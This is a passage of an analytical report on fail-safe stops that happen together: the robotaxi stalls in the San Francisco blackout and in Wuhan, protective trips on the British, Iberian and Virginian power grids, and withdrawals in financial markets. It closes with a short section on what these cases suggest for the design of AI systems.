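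Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or responders had to retrieve the rest by hand. Very few cars had broken down, but the percentage doesn't show how long they were stopped, since a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once. If every stop lasted the minimum of 120 seconds, the 1,593 stops would total 53 hours, an average of about five cars stopped at any one time over the eleven hours. If the average stop lasted ten minutes, the total would be about 265 hours, an average of 24 cars stopped at a time, with presumably many more at the peak. The harm depends heavily on how many cars were stopped at the peak, which Waymo has not released. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

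The ratio of 1,593 stops to 7,000 crossings, more than one to five, is not a failure rate. Some of the stops were nowhere near a dark signal, and a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove across may well be counted in both figures. Because the 7,000 crossings may include such delays, they don't show that the cars crossed promptly.

### The city's account

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), responded in February with a filing on behalf of the city's emergency management, fire and police departments. A committee of the Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March. According to the Transportation Authority's summary, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and first responders did so in at least two of those cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters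 heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff were on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, conceded that the company had not performed well. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that he also took full responsibility for the communication gaps.

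Waymo and the city agree closely on how many cars were retrieved. If over 96% of 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, at most 63 did not, which matches the city's figure. Waymo adds that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the flow of traffic. It knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, the same number the city reports, but declines in its filing to speculate about what else the responders experienced.

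The evidence that robotaxis obstructed fire crews is good but not uniform. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood reported both obstructions soon after the blackout, but a fire department spokesperson could not confirm them at the time. The mayor's 5:46 PM text supports the report about Grant Avenue, since he was passing on an alert from responders while the fire was burning. At the hearing, the fire department's deputy chief of operations described a milder incident, in which a Waymo encroached on a scene where his crew was already working and a firefighter had to deal with it.

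Later in 2026, Fast Company examined hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли* summarizes the investigation in Russian. Six Waymo cars blocked one intersection at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven closed a road at Alamo Square. The crew heading for the substation lost several minutes freeing a stuck car. Dispatchers spent almost three hours on the phone with Waymo on a day when 911 calls rose by 40%. The blackout itself must account for much of that rise, but the time on hold still tied up dispatchers when the service was already short of staff.

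If the same 1,593 stops had come a few at a time over several months, the remote staff would have answered most of them quickly, no dispatcher would have spent 53 minutes on hold, and the clusters of six and seven cars would hardly have formed. It is less clear how much of the ambulance's 40-minute delay came from the cars stopping together, because a single robotaxi can block an ambulance on an ordinary day. According to GSMinfo's summary, Cummings puts the average time to resolve such a delay at about 20 minutes, so perhaps half of the ambulance's delay came from the crowding, though this is a rough guess from one incident.

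Responsibility for the general gridlock is even harder to divide. In its blog post, Waymo blames mainly the outage and the number of dead signals, which forced police officers to direct traffic. The city's light rail and the regional BART trains also had to cut service. Robotaxis made the congestion worse in places, but there seems to be no estimate of how bad it would have been without them.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

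Three months later, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. Some stopped on elevated roads, and some riders were stuck for up to two hours.

It remains unknown whether the cars in Wuhan stopped as a fallback their designers intended or because something failed, and the two look the same from outside. The cars may have detected a fault, such as a lost connection to the control centre, and stopped as programmed. In that case the Wuhan stoppage was the same kind of event as the one in San Francisco, and the designers could reconsider the rule that made the cars stop. Alternatively, a shared system may have crashed and left the cars unable to drive. A different stopping rule would then have made no difference, and the remedy would be a backup for the system that crashed.

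On an ordinary street, a passenger in a stopped robotaxi can usually get out and walk. An elevated road often has no pavement and fast traffic on both sides, so leaving the car may be more dangerous than staying in it. A long stop there is worse than one at a kerb, and when help has to reach 100 cars, the last riders are bound to wait a long time.

The Wuhan stoppage is therefore good evidence that one event can stop a large part of a fleet at once, but weak evidence about fail-safe design.

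### Smaller clusters

The oldest case in this group is from San Francisco in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a neighbourhood of narrow streets. The cars, which belonged to Cruise, then a General Motors company, stood in the traffic lanes and could not move. The blackout involved 829 cars, but about ten were enough to block streets in North Beach because they were so close together. Tandon and colleagues take the case from an application for a rehearing that SFMTA (2023) and other city agencies made to the utilities commission that September, when San Francisco was fighting the state's approval of Cruise's expanded driverless service.

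Tandon and colleagues also describe a storm in Austin during which several robotaxis pulled over as a safety response. Some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and police had to intervene. This is one of the clearest examples of simultaneous fallback on the public record. The cars had not broken down, and the storm was a sensible reason to stop. Each car did roughly what its designers wanted, but some stopped in poor places.

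On 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park at the southern end of the bridge. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident database, reports that some ran out of battery power and needed towing, but that no one was injured. Trock (2026) writes in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Mayor Lurie afterwards approached the state about how robotaxis had worsened the jam.

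A car waiting in a traffic jam is still doing its normal task, so this was not a fallback at first. It became a failure when the battery ran out, and by then the car could not pull over. The robotaxis did not start the jam, and human drivers sat in it too, but it was a shared trigger because it drained many similar cars over the same few hours. A rule that a car should keep its place and wait therefore has limits, since waiting also uses energy.

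On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance. It then paused service at about 11 AM. Even so, one car blocked traffic at the flooded corner of Oak and Cole Streets, and another sat disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

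The early pause may well have helped limit the disruption to two stalled cars, compared with the scenes of the previous December, since a car in the depot can't block an intersection. But it may not explain the whole difference. A flood and a blackout put different demands on the cars, and the figure of two counts only the stalls that the entry describes, since there is no official count. The pause also left riders without the service on a day of heavy rain, and it was still suspended at 3 PM.

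### Classifying the incidents

In one of the few systematic attempts to classify such cases, Tandon and colleagues list 11 publicly reported incidents from 2022 to 2026. They assign each to one or more parts of the driving system: perception (recognizing what is there), planning (deciding what to do) and control (carrying it out). They assign seven incidents to control, six to planning and five to perception. They classify the North Beach cluster as a control problem and the Austin storm as a planning problem.

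The scheme is useful to engineers for improving a car. The Austin cars, for example, needed a better way to choose where to stop. It is less useful for explaining simultaneous fallback, because all three categories refer to parts inside one vehicle. Labeling a failure "control" does not explain what affected ten Cruise cars in the same minute. The San Francisco blackout would be hard to classify, because the cars could generally recognize the dead signals and cross them, and the bottleneck was in the control room. Tandon and colleagues mention a power outage in their text, but their table has no row for it.

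Only two of the 11 rows describe a group of cars stopping for a shared reason. Several others don't describe harmful stops. In one, a car drove away from police officers, and in another, cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. Five of the 11 come from a single hearing in the California legislature in April 2024. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and not comprehensive, but hope it is representative. That is doubtful because the list is drawn from news reports and hearings, where a car that blocks an ambulance is more likely to appear than one that waits harmlessly at a kerb.

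The paper gives no rates, so it can't establish how often robotaxis stop badly or whether they are getting better. That would take a count of all stops and the number of trips or miles driven. The public records that Fast Company gathered don't include these figures either. San Francisco's bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the emergency management department records dozens of incidents a month. But Waymo's fleet has grown from about 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout to more than 4,000, so incidents could increase even if each car improved.

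Waymo's quarterly reports to the utilities commission include better data on stoppages, but the company claims confidentiality for them and described its release of the blackout figures as a voluntary exception. Without the count for an ordinary Saturday, nobody outside the company and the commission can work out how many of the 1,593 stops would have happened anyway.

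## What have power grids learned from equipment that disconnects to protect itself?

Grid operators publish far more about their simultaneous stops than robotaxi companies do. After a large disturbance, an official review usually lists what disconnected, the second it disconnected and how many megawatts it carried. In many of these disturbances, most of the equipment that disconnected was undamaged because it had switched itself off to avoid damage.

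### Why equipment leaves the grid

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to supply as much power as customers draw at every moment. The immediate buffer against a mismatch is the energy stored in heavy, spinning turbines and generators. These machines turn in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When a power station disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power, and the remaining machines slow down as they give up energy to cover the shortfall. When a large customer disconnects, the machines speed up because they are receiving more energy than the grid is drawing.

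The energy $E$ in the spinning machines rises with the square of their speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of it. After a sudden shortage of power $\Delta P$, the frequency $f$ therefore starts to fall at the rate

$$\frac{f\,\Delta P}{2E}.$$

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines and loses 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. If nothing replaces the lost power, the grid's frequency falls by 0.125 Hz every second and reaches 49 Hz in eight seconds. Operators therefore pay the owners of batteries and partly loaded power stations to raise their output automatically within seconds.

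Voltage varies more from place to place. A short circuit lowers it over a wide area until switches isolate the faulty line, usually within a tenth of a second. Lightly loaded lines can raise it too high. Excess voltage breaks down insulation, low frequency can make turbine blades vibrate until they crack, and a server's power supply can keep the server running through an interruption of only about 20 milliseconds. Protective relays and control software therefore disconnect equipment when voltage or frequency leaves a set range, which engineers call tripping. Small generators also trip to protect people. If part of the local network separates from the main grid, a generator that keeps it live can electrocute a repair worker who believes the line is dead.

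Each protective disconnection, or trip, is a fail-safe response that relies on the rest of the grid to make up the difference. A generator that trips on low frequency lowers the frequency further, which brings the next generator closer to its own limit.

### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California spread towards a corridor of high-voltage lines. Faults on four lines led to the loss of nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation, according to the National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, investigated the loss in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The solar plants' inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating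 current, had stopped feeding in power, although the fire had not cut the plants off.

*The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, from the grid engineers' association ESIG, gives two reasons why inverters stopped. Some reacted to a false frequency reading. A fault briefly distorts the electrical wave, so an inverter that calculates frequency from a nearly instantaneous sample can get a value far from the true one. Others stopped because their owners or manufacturers had set them to do so whenever the voltage fell below 90% or rose above 110% of normal.

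The false reading was a defect, since the grid's frequency was never near the level that should cause a trip. The voltage cut-off worked as set, but the setting was poor for a large power source. Any nearby short circuit can push the voltage below 90% for a few hundredths of a second, so plants with this setting could all stop after a fault the network had already dealt with.

The western grid absorbed the loss without a blackout, but the problem persisted. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from the regional reliability body WECC, describes four more cases between March and June 2024. The largest cut solar and wind power by 1,046 MW. In all four, the network's own protection had cleared the initial fault normally.

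### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The fault was routine, and the network cleared it within 80 milliseconds. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, reconstructs the power losses that followed.

| When | What stopped | MW | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | Small local generators | about 150 | Protection reacted to the shift in the voltage wave |
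| Within about 1 second | Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 | Its voltage control became unstable |
| Within about 1 second | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 | Speed sensors disagreed |
| As frequency fell | Small local generators | 350–430 | Frequency was falling faster than 0.125 Hz per second |
| About 1 minute | Gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | Excess steam pressure |
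| At 49 Hz | Probably small local generators | about 200 | Protection set to trip at 49 Hz |

The operator held enough reserve to replace 1,000 MW. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of generation within seconds and had lost at least 1,990 MW after about a minute. When the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz, local networks automatically cut off 1.15 million customers to save the rest of the system. This removed 892 MW of demand, but it reduced the load on the transmission grid by only 350 MW, because about 550 MW of small generation was apparently lost at the same moment. Ofgem could not explain why the small generation was lost.

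The small generators tripped for different reasons. The system operator regards the initial loss of 150 MW as a normal consequence of a lightning strike. Other generators tripped on the rate of change of frequency, as their owners had set them to do under an older code. The old limit was 0.125 Hz per second, because a faster fall can mean that a generator has separated from the main grid. These generators were still connected, and Ofgem calls their trips unnecessary. Some of the generators that tripped at 49 Hz reportedly did so in error, which Ofgem links to poor compliance with the code. At Hornsea and Little Barford, the plants' own controls and sensors failed when the rules required both plants to stay on.

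All customers had power again within 45 minutes, but the railway took much longer to recover. Twenty-nine trains shut down when the grid frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some of them, but 22 stayed locked until a technician arrived, blocking the lines into two London terminals. Stopping is a standard fail-safe for trains, but here the restart rule did more harm than the stop. The rail standards gave 47 Hz as the lower operating limit but required normal running only between 49 and 51 Hz, and the train settings appear to have followed the narrower range. Ofgem concluded that an automatic reset once the frequency recovered would have prevented this disruption.

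Engineers had already begun to correct the small generators' settings before the blackout. *GB Power System* (2019), an interim government-led review, called for a reassessment of the timetable for the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme. Under the programme's new setting, a generator disconnects only if the grid's frequency changes by more than 1 Hz per second, eight times the old limit, for at least half a second.

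### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

German engineers found a similar flaw in their rules before it caused a blackout. The rules for low-voltage networks required solar inverters to switch off immediately if frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. High frequency means too much generation, so this was reasonable while solar power was scarce. But by about 2011, some 9,000 MW of solar capacity could have switched off at that one frequency on a sunny day. The continental grid holds enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. A modest surplus could therefore have become a shortage three times as large as the reserve within moments.

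Grid frequency could also reach the threshold in practice. In November 2006, the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 Hz.

An ordinance of July 2012 required local network operators to retrofit more than 300,000 solar installations above 10 kilowatts, in stages up to the end of 2014. The owners only had to cooperate. The preferred change replaced the abrupt switch-off with a gradual reduction. Above 50.2 Hz, an inverter reduces its output by 40% for each additional hertz, so at 50.7 Hz it still delivers 80% of what it was producing. The response is therefore fail-degraded up to 51.5 Hz, where the inverter disconnects. Some older inverters could only be on or off, so technicians gave them different switch-off points between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. If the whole 9,000 MW were spread evenly over that range, each rise of 0.1 Hz would remove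 750 MW, which the reserve could cover, and the frequency would probably stop rising long before the last inverter switched off.

Both changes made the inverters' total response proportional to the size of the surplus, though they did little to improve how well each inverter protected itself. The inverters didn't need to communicate with each other, because each one can measure the frequency where it connects to the grid.

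### Data centres that count to three

Grid planners have traditionally worried about losing generators, but a large customer that suddenly disconnects also upsets the balance between supply and demand. Shortly after 7 PM on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line in case the fault had cleared, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each one, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

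About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, batteries normally take over during a voltage dip, and the centre returns to grid power once the voltage recovers. Many operators had added a rule that if the equipment detected three dips within a minute, the centre would switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy in a set of NERC slides, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

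Nearly everything in this case worked as set. The network protection cleared each fault properly, the line's switches followed their programme, and the data centres kept their servers running. The counting rule didn't breach any ride-through requirement, because NERC's standards had none for large loads. The harm arose because nobody had checked the line's switching sequence against the data centres' counting rule, though each was sensible on its own. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above normal, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supports it. Power Magazine notes that such a disturbance doesn't show up as a problem in a data centre's own log, which helps explain why the industry took so long to respond. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) reports similar drops in demand at cryptocurrency mines after faults that the network had cleared normally.

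A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, the failure of another 230 kV line caused data centres to disconnect 2,970 MW of demand. This raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW then disconnected because the voltage was too high. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, less than the sum of these figures, possibly because some demand had already returned. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes without significant effects on reliability, but the chair of its operating committee said that the centres were disconnecting too early.

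The second wave gives a rough value for the feedback, which has not yet been measured for robotaxis. Each megawatt lost in the first wave caused about 0.37 MW of further disconnections. Because this is below 1, the chain died out, consistent with the earlier formula for cascading stops. The chain of disconnections on the Iberian grid did not die out.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 PM on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people and that parts of Spain had no electricity for 16 hours. It was the first blackout in Europe caused by high voltage.

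Alternating current carries some power, known as reactive power, that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Under Spanish rules, most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose, and a plant that tripped absorbed none at all.

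ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence. At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 MW near Granada after a transformer tripped on high voltage. Nineteen seconds later, it lost another 727 MW near Badajoz, and within about another second it lost 928 MW in several provinces. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and set off the next. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW.

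Much of the protection was set wrongly. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the requirements. Some plants disconnected at voltages they were required to withstand, and others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Enlit World adds that some relays measured the voltage away from where the plant connected to the grid.

But even correct settings left almost no room between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a reading of 435.4 kV at one of the Badajoz trips, though the investigators warned that the loss of generation itself may have affected the reading.

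The parties disagree about which failing mattered most. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, held in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that the disconnection that started the collapse was incorrect and that conventional power stations had not absorbed as much reactive power as they were required to. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points instead to persistent overvoltage on the Spanish grid and notes that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for that review, so interested parties wrote or funded both accounts. The European panel's findings support parts of each. In its simulations, larger margins of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

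Correct settings alone would probably have given staff more time. That might have helped, because only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was in use at 12:32, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand. But if the voltage had kept rising, correctly set plants would still have tripped a little later.

The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, the same kind that had saved the British grid in 2019. In Spain and Portugal it worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared for too little generation and low frequency. EPRI notes that cutting off customers can even raise the voltage, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

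### The largest single loss

Grid planners decide how much reserve to hold with a rule usually called N−1, which requires a system of N components to survive the loss of any one of them. On the day of Britain's 2019 blackout, the largest single source supplied 967 MW, Utility Week reports, so the operator's 1,000 MW of reserve narrowly met the requirement. The Spanish grid also passed its N−1 calculations on the morning of its collapse, according to Digital Substation.

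The rule works if components fail separately. A shared setting undermines it by making many components disconnect at once, just as a high beta factor undermines redundant equipment. The British generators that tripped on the rate of change were small and scattered, and no planner would have listed any of them as the largest loss. Together they removed up to 430 MW, more than Little Barford's steam turbine did. Planners can hold a bigger reserve for such cases, but customers pay for it all year. Changing the settings is usually cheaper, but someone has to know what they are. In 2019, neither the national operator nor the local networks could see the output of small generators in real time.

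### Ride-through rules

A ride-through rule requires equipment to stay connected and working through a disturbance of a stated size and duration. Engineers draw the rule as a curve of voltage against time. The deeper the voltage dip, the shorter the time the equipment must endure it.

IEEE 1547, the American standard for small generators on local networks, reversed its approach within 15 years. Under the 2003 edition, a generator had to disconnect within two seconds if the voltage fell to 60% of normal. Under the strictest category of the 2018 edition, it must keep operating at that voltage for at least ten seconds. IEEE 2800, published in 2022, requires large solar, wind and battery plants on the transmission grid to keep supplying current during most voltage dips, which rules out what many inverters did during the Blue Cut fire. The standard is binding only where a grid operator or regulator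 adopts it.

NERC's standard PRC-024 defines a "no-trip zone" of voltages and frequencies in which a generator's protection must not disconnect it. Outside the zone, the generator may trip but doesn't have to. The standard didn't cover inverters that stopped supplying power without formally tripping. A newer standard, PRC-029, sets requirements for how inverter-based plants perform during a disturbance, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved it in July 2025.

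Rules for large computing loads are at an earlier stage. In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which requires new loads of 75 MW or more to let the grid operator cut them off in a power shortage. This is compatible with ride-through, because the operator may need a data centre to disconnect in an emergency, but only on instruction and by a known amount. In September 2025, NERC issued an alert with non-binding recommendations to utilities on large loads.

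On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest data-centre loss, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads. PJM reports that the first set is due by 31 December 2026 but will not include minimum voltage or frequency ride-through requirements, which NERC expects to cover in 2027. PJM compares the problem to the one it had with solar and wind inverters, for which it introduced voluntary guidelines in 2019. The four western disturbances of 2024 suggest that changing equipment already in use is harder than writing a rule.

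### What carries over to AI systems

Part of this experience applies directly to AI. Planners should count all units that share a stopping rule as one unit, however small each is, so the largest single loss for a robotaxi fleet on one software version is the whole fleet. Like the 50.2 Hz rule, Waymo's check at dark traffic lights was an old setting from a time when few units followed it.

The European panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation, since a wrong setting often shows up in small events first. AI companies could likewise investigate unnecessary stops and refusals, which are easy to dismiss one at a time. They could also check whether a stopped system can restart by itself, which the British trains could not do.

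The German solution is harder for AI systems to copy. Every inverter can measure the whole grid's surplus almost instantly, directly from the grid's frequency, and adjust its response to that total. A car or a language model has no comparable signal of how many others have stopped.

Ride-through curves also depend on disturbances that engineers can measure. Some AI triggers are measurable too. A company could require its cars to keep driving safely through a 30-second radio outage, or its software to keep working through the loss of one data centre, and then test whether they do. But there is no agreed unit for how unfamiliar an input is, and a slight change may matter more than a large one, so nobody can specify in advance how unusual a street scene a model must handle.

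The confidence score is a poor substitute, for much the same reason that the Blue Cut inverters misread the frequency. The disturbance that makes a correct reading important also corrupts it. Engineers could fix the inverters' calculation by comparing its results with the true frequency, but when a model faces something new, there is often no true value to compare with until after it has acted.

Equipment makers also know roughly what their products can survive. They can apply 120% of normal voltage to a transformer in a laboratory and measure how long the insulation lasts. If they get the limit wrong, the damage falls mainly on the equipment and its owner, although protection that keeps repair workers from being electrocuted is an important exception. A self-driving car that keeps going in conditions it can't handle may hit a pedestrian. A rule that forces the car to keep going therefore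 needs stronger evidence than a rule that forces an inverter to stay on, and that evidence is harder to get.

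## What happens when automated traders and lenders withdraw at the same moment?

In a stock market, market makers can withdraw to protect themselves, much as a power station disconnects. A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell a share throughout the day. If it buys at $49.99 and sells at $50.01, it earns two cents on each share. In return, someone who wants to sell at 2:45 PM doesn't have to wait for another investor who wants to buy the same share at that moment. Computer programs now do most of this work.

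The firm risks a fall in price between buying and selling. When a price drops 5% in a few minutes, the cause may be real news or a faulty data feed, and the program usually can't tell which. Firms therefore set limits in advance, and if prices move beyond them, the program withdraws its offers until someone has checked what happened. Without such a stop, losses can mount quickly (in 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour). The pause does the market little harm as long as other firms keep trading.

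### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case in which the other firms also stopped trading is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary of their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

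Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 PM a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same number had taken the company more than five hours.

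High-speed trading firms bought the first contracts, but they rarely hold more than three or four thousand in total, so they soon began selling too. With few outside buyers left, they traded the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 of them and ended up with only about 200 more than before. This inflated the trading volume, which alone determined how fast the fund's program tried to sell. For every 100 contracts that changed hands in one minute, the program tried to sell nine in the next. Early that morning, standing offers to buy E-Minis had totalled nearly $6 billion. By 2:45 PM they were down to $58 million, and the fund still had about $2.2 billion to sell.

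At 2:45:28 PM the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 PM. The pause gave buyers time to return, but we can't tell from a single case whether the low price would have brought them back anyway. The US government later blamed a trader, Navinder Sarao, for contributing to the initial fall by placing orders he intended to cancel, but some researchers doubt that explanation.

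### Shares without buyers

The second half of the crash more closely resembles a fleet of stopped cars. As the futures began to recover, the programs that many firms used to trade individual shares paused because prices had crossed their limits. Staff then had to decide whether to continue trading. They asked whether the data was wrong and whether their computers could handle the volume, and several feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. They also worried that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. If a firm bought a plunging share and sold a similar one to balance the risk, and an exchange then cancelled the purchase, the firm would be left with only the sale.

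Each firm, considered alone, had sensible reasons to be careful. Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number left the market. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Brokers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves began sending most of them to the public exchanges, where offers to buy were already running out.

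Sell orders kept arriving. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. If someone who owns a $50 share sets the level at $45, the broker sells for whatever anyone will pay once the price falls to $45. That afternoon, the highest remaining offer was sometimes one cent. Market makers had to quote a buying and a selling price at all times, but The TRADE, a magazine for professional investors, explains that they could meet this duty in name with a "stub quote". This is a price so far from the going rate that the firm doesn't expect anyone to accept it, such as a cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. Like the solar inverters that stayed connected to the grid but supplied no power, these firms stayed in the market but provided no service. The SEC later approved rules that effectively banned stub quotes.

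Between 2:40 and 3:00 PM, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 PM levels. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades. An investor who sold shares at half their earlier price did not meet the 60% threshold and presumably had to bear the loss. Still, more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price, and most prices were back to normal by 3:00 PM.

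Keeping the programs on would not clearly have been better, because a rule against pausing would have kept some extra sellers in the market along with the buyers. High-speed firms in the share market traded more as volume rose, and overall they were selling. A study of the crash published on the LSE (London School of Economics) blogs found that such firms buy before prices rise and sell before they fall, unlike traditional market makers. An SEC staff report on algorithmic trading (2020) concluded that it has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make periods of stress worse.

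### Single-share halts on 24 August 2015

Regulators responded to the flash crash by introducing trading pauses for individual shares. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* describes the current version, called "limit up-limit down". The exchanges set a price band around the average price of the last five minutes, and if offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

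Trading pauses faced a hard test on the morning of 24 August 2015. According to a staff research note by the SEC, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell to at least 10% below their previous closing price within 15 minutes of the opening. Trading then paused in many securities, including a large number of exchange-traded funds and similar products, whose shares trade on an exchange like a company's but represent a basket of other investments. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said some of these products appeared to have traded far below the value of what they held.

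On an ordinary day, such a gap closes quickly. If a fund costs less than the shares in it, a trading firm buys the fund, sells the shares and keeps the difference, which pushes the two prices together. The firm can't sell shares that have stopped trading, and it can't be sure what they are worth. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 companies and trading in 20 has paused. If those 20 might reopen anywhere between their last price and 20% below it, the fund's value is uncertain by 4%. A careful market maker will then offer perhaps 4% less for the fund, or make no offer. Violent price moves in many of the shares still trading may also have contributed to the discounts.

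Although each halt stopped both buyers and sellers of one share, the fund's owners could still sell while the fund itself was trading. The firms that would normally have bought from them had lost the prices they relied on.

### Halting the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker avoids this by stopping trading in every share at once. US exchanges adopted one after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Connault's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* reports that it stopped trading only once, in 1997, before the pandemic reached the markets in March 2020. Under the rules in force that month, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stopped it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closed the market for the day. The first two levels didn't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

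| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 AM | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 AM | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 AM | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 PM | −5.2% |

The halts were meant to keep trading orderly. They did not prevent the losses, since on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. During a halt, many exchanges still accept orders and hold them in a queue. Each share then reopens with an auction that matches the waiting buyers and sellers, so a sell order no longer goes through at a cent because buyers are a few minutes late. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that second-to-second price swings subsided soon after the reopenings and that every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It concluded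 that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm.

The exchanges wrote that report with advice from trading firms, so they were assessing their own mechanism. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study of the same four halts, is slightly less favorable. It found that prices moved more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened immediately after trading reopened, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Investment Executive reports that the exchanges' trade group similarly found that selling pressure eased and gaps widened. These findings are moderately good evidence that the halts brought buyers back, but they don't show what would have happened on those days without them. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, has asked whether it was necessary to stop the market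 so often during a genuine economic shock.

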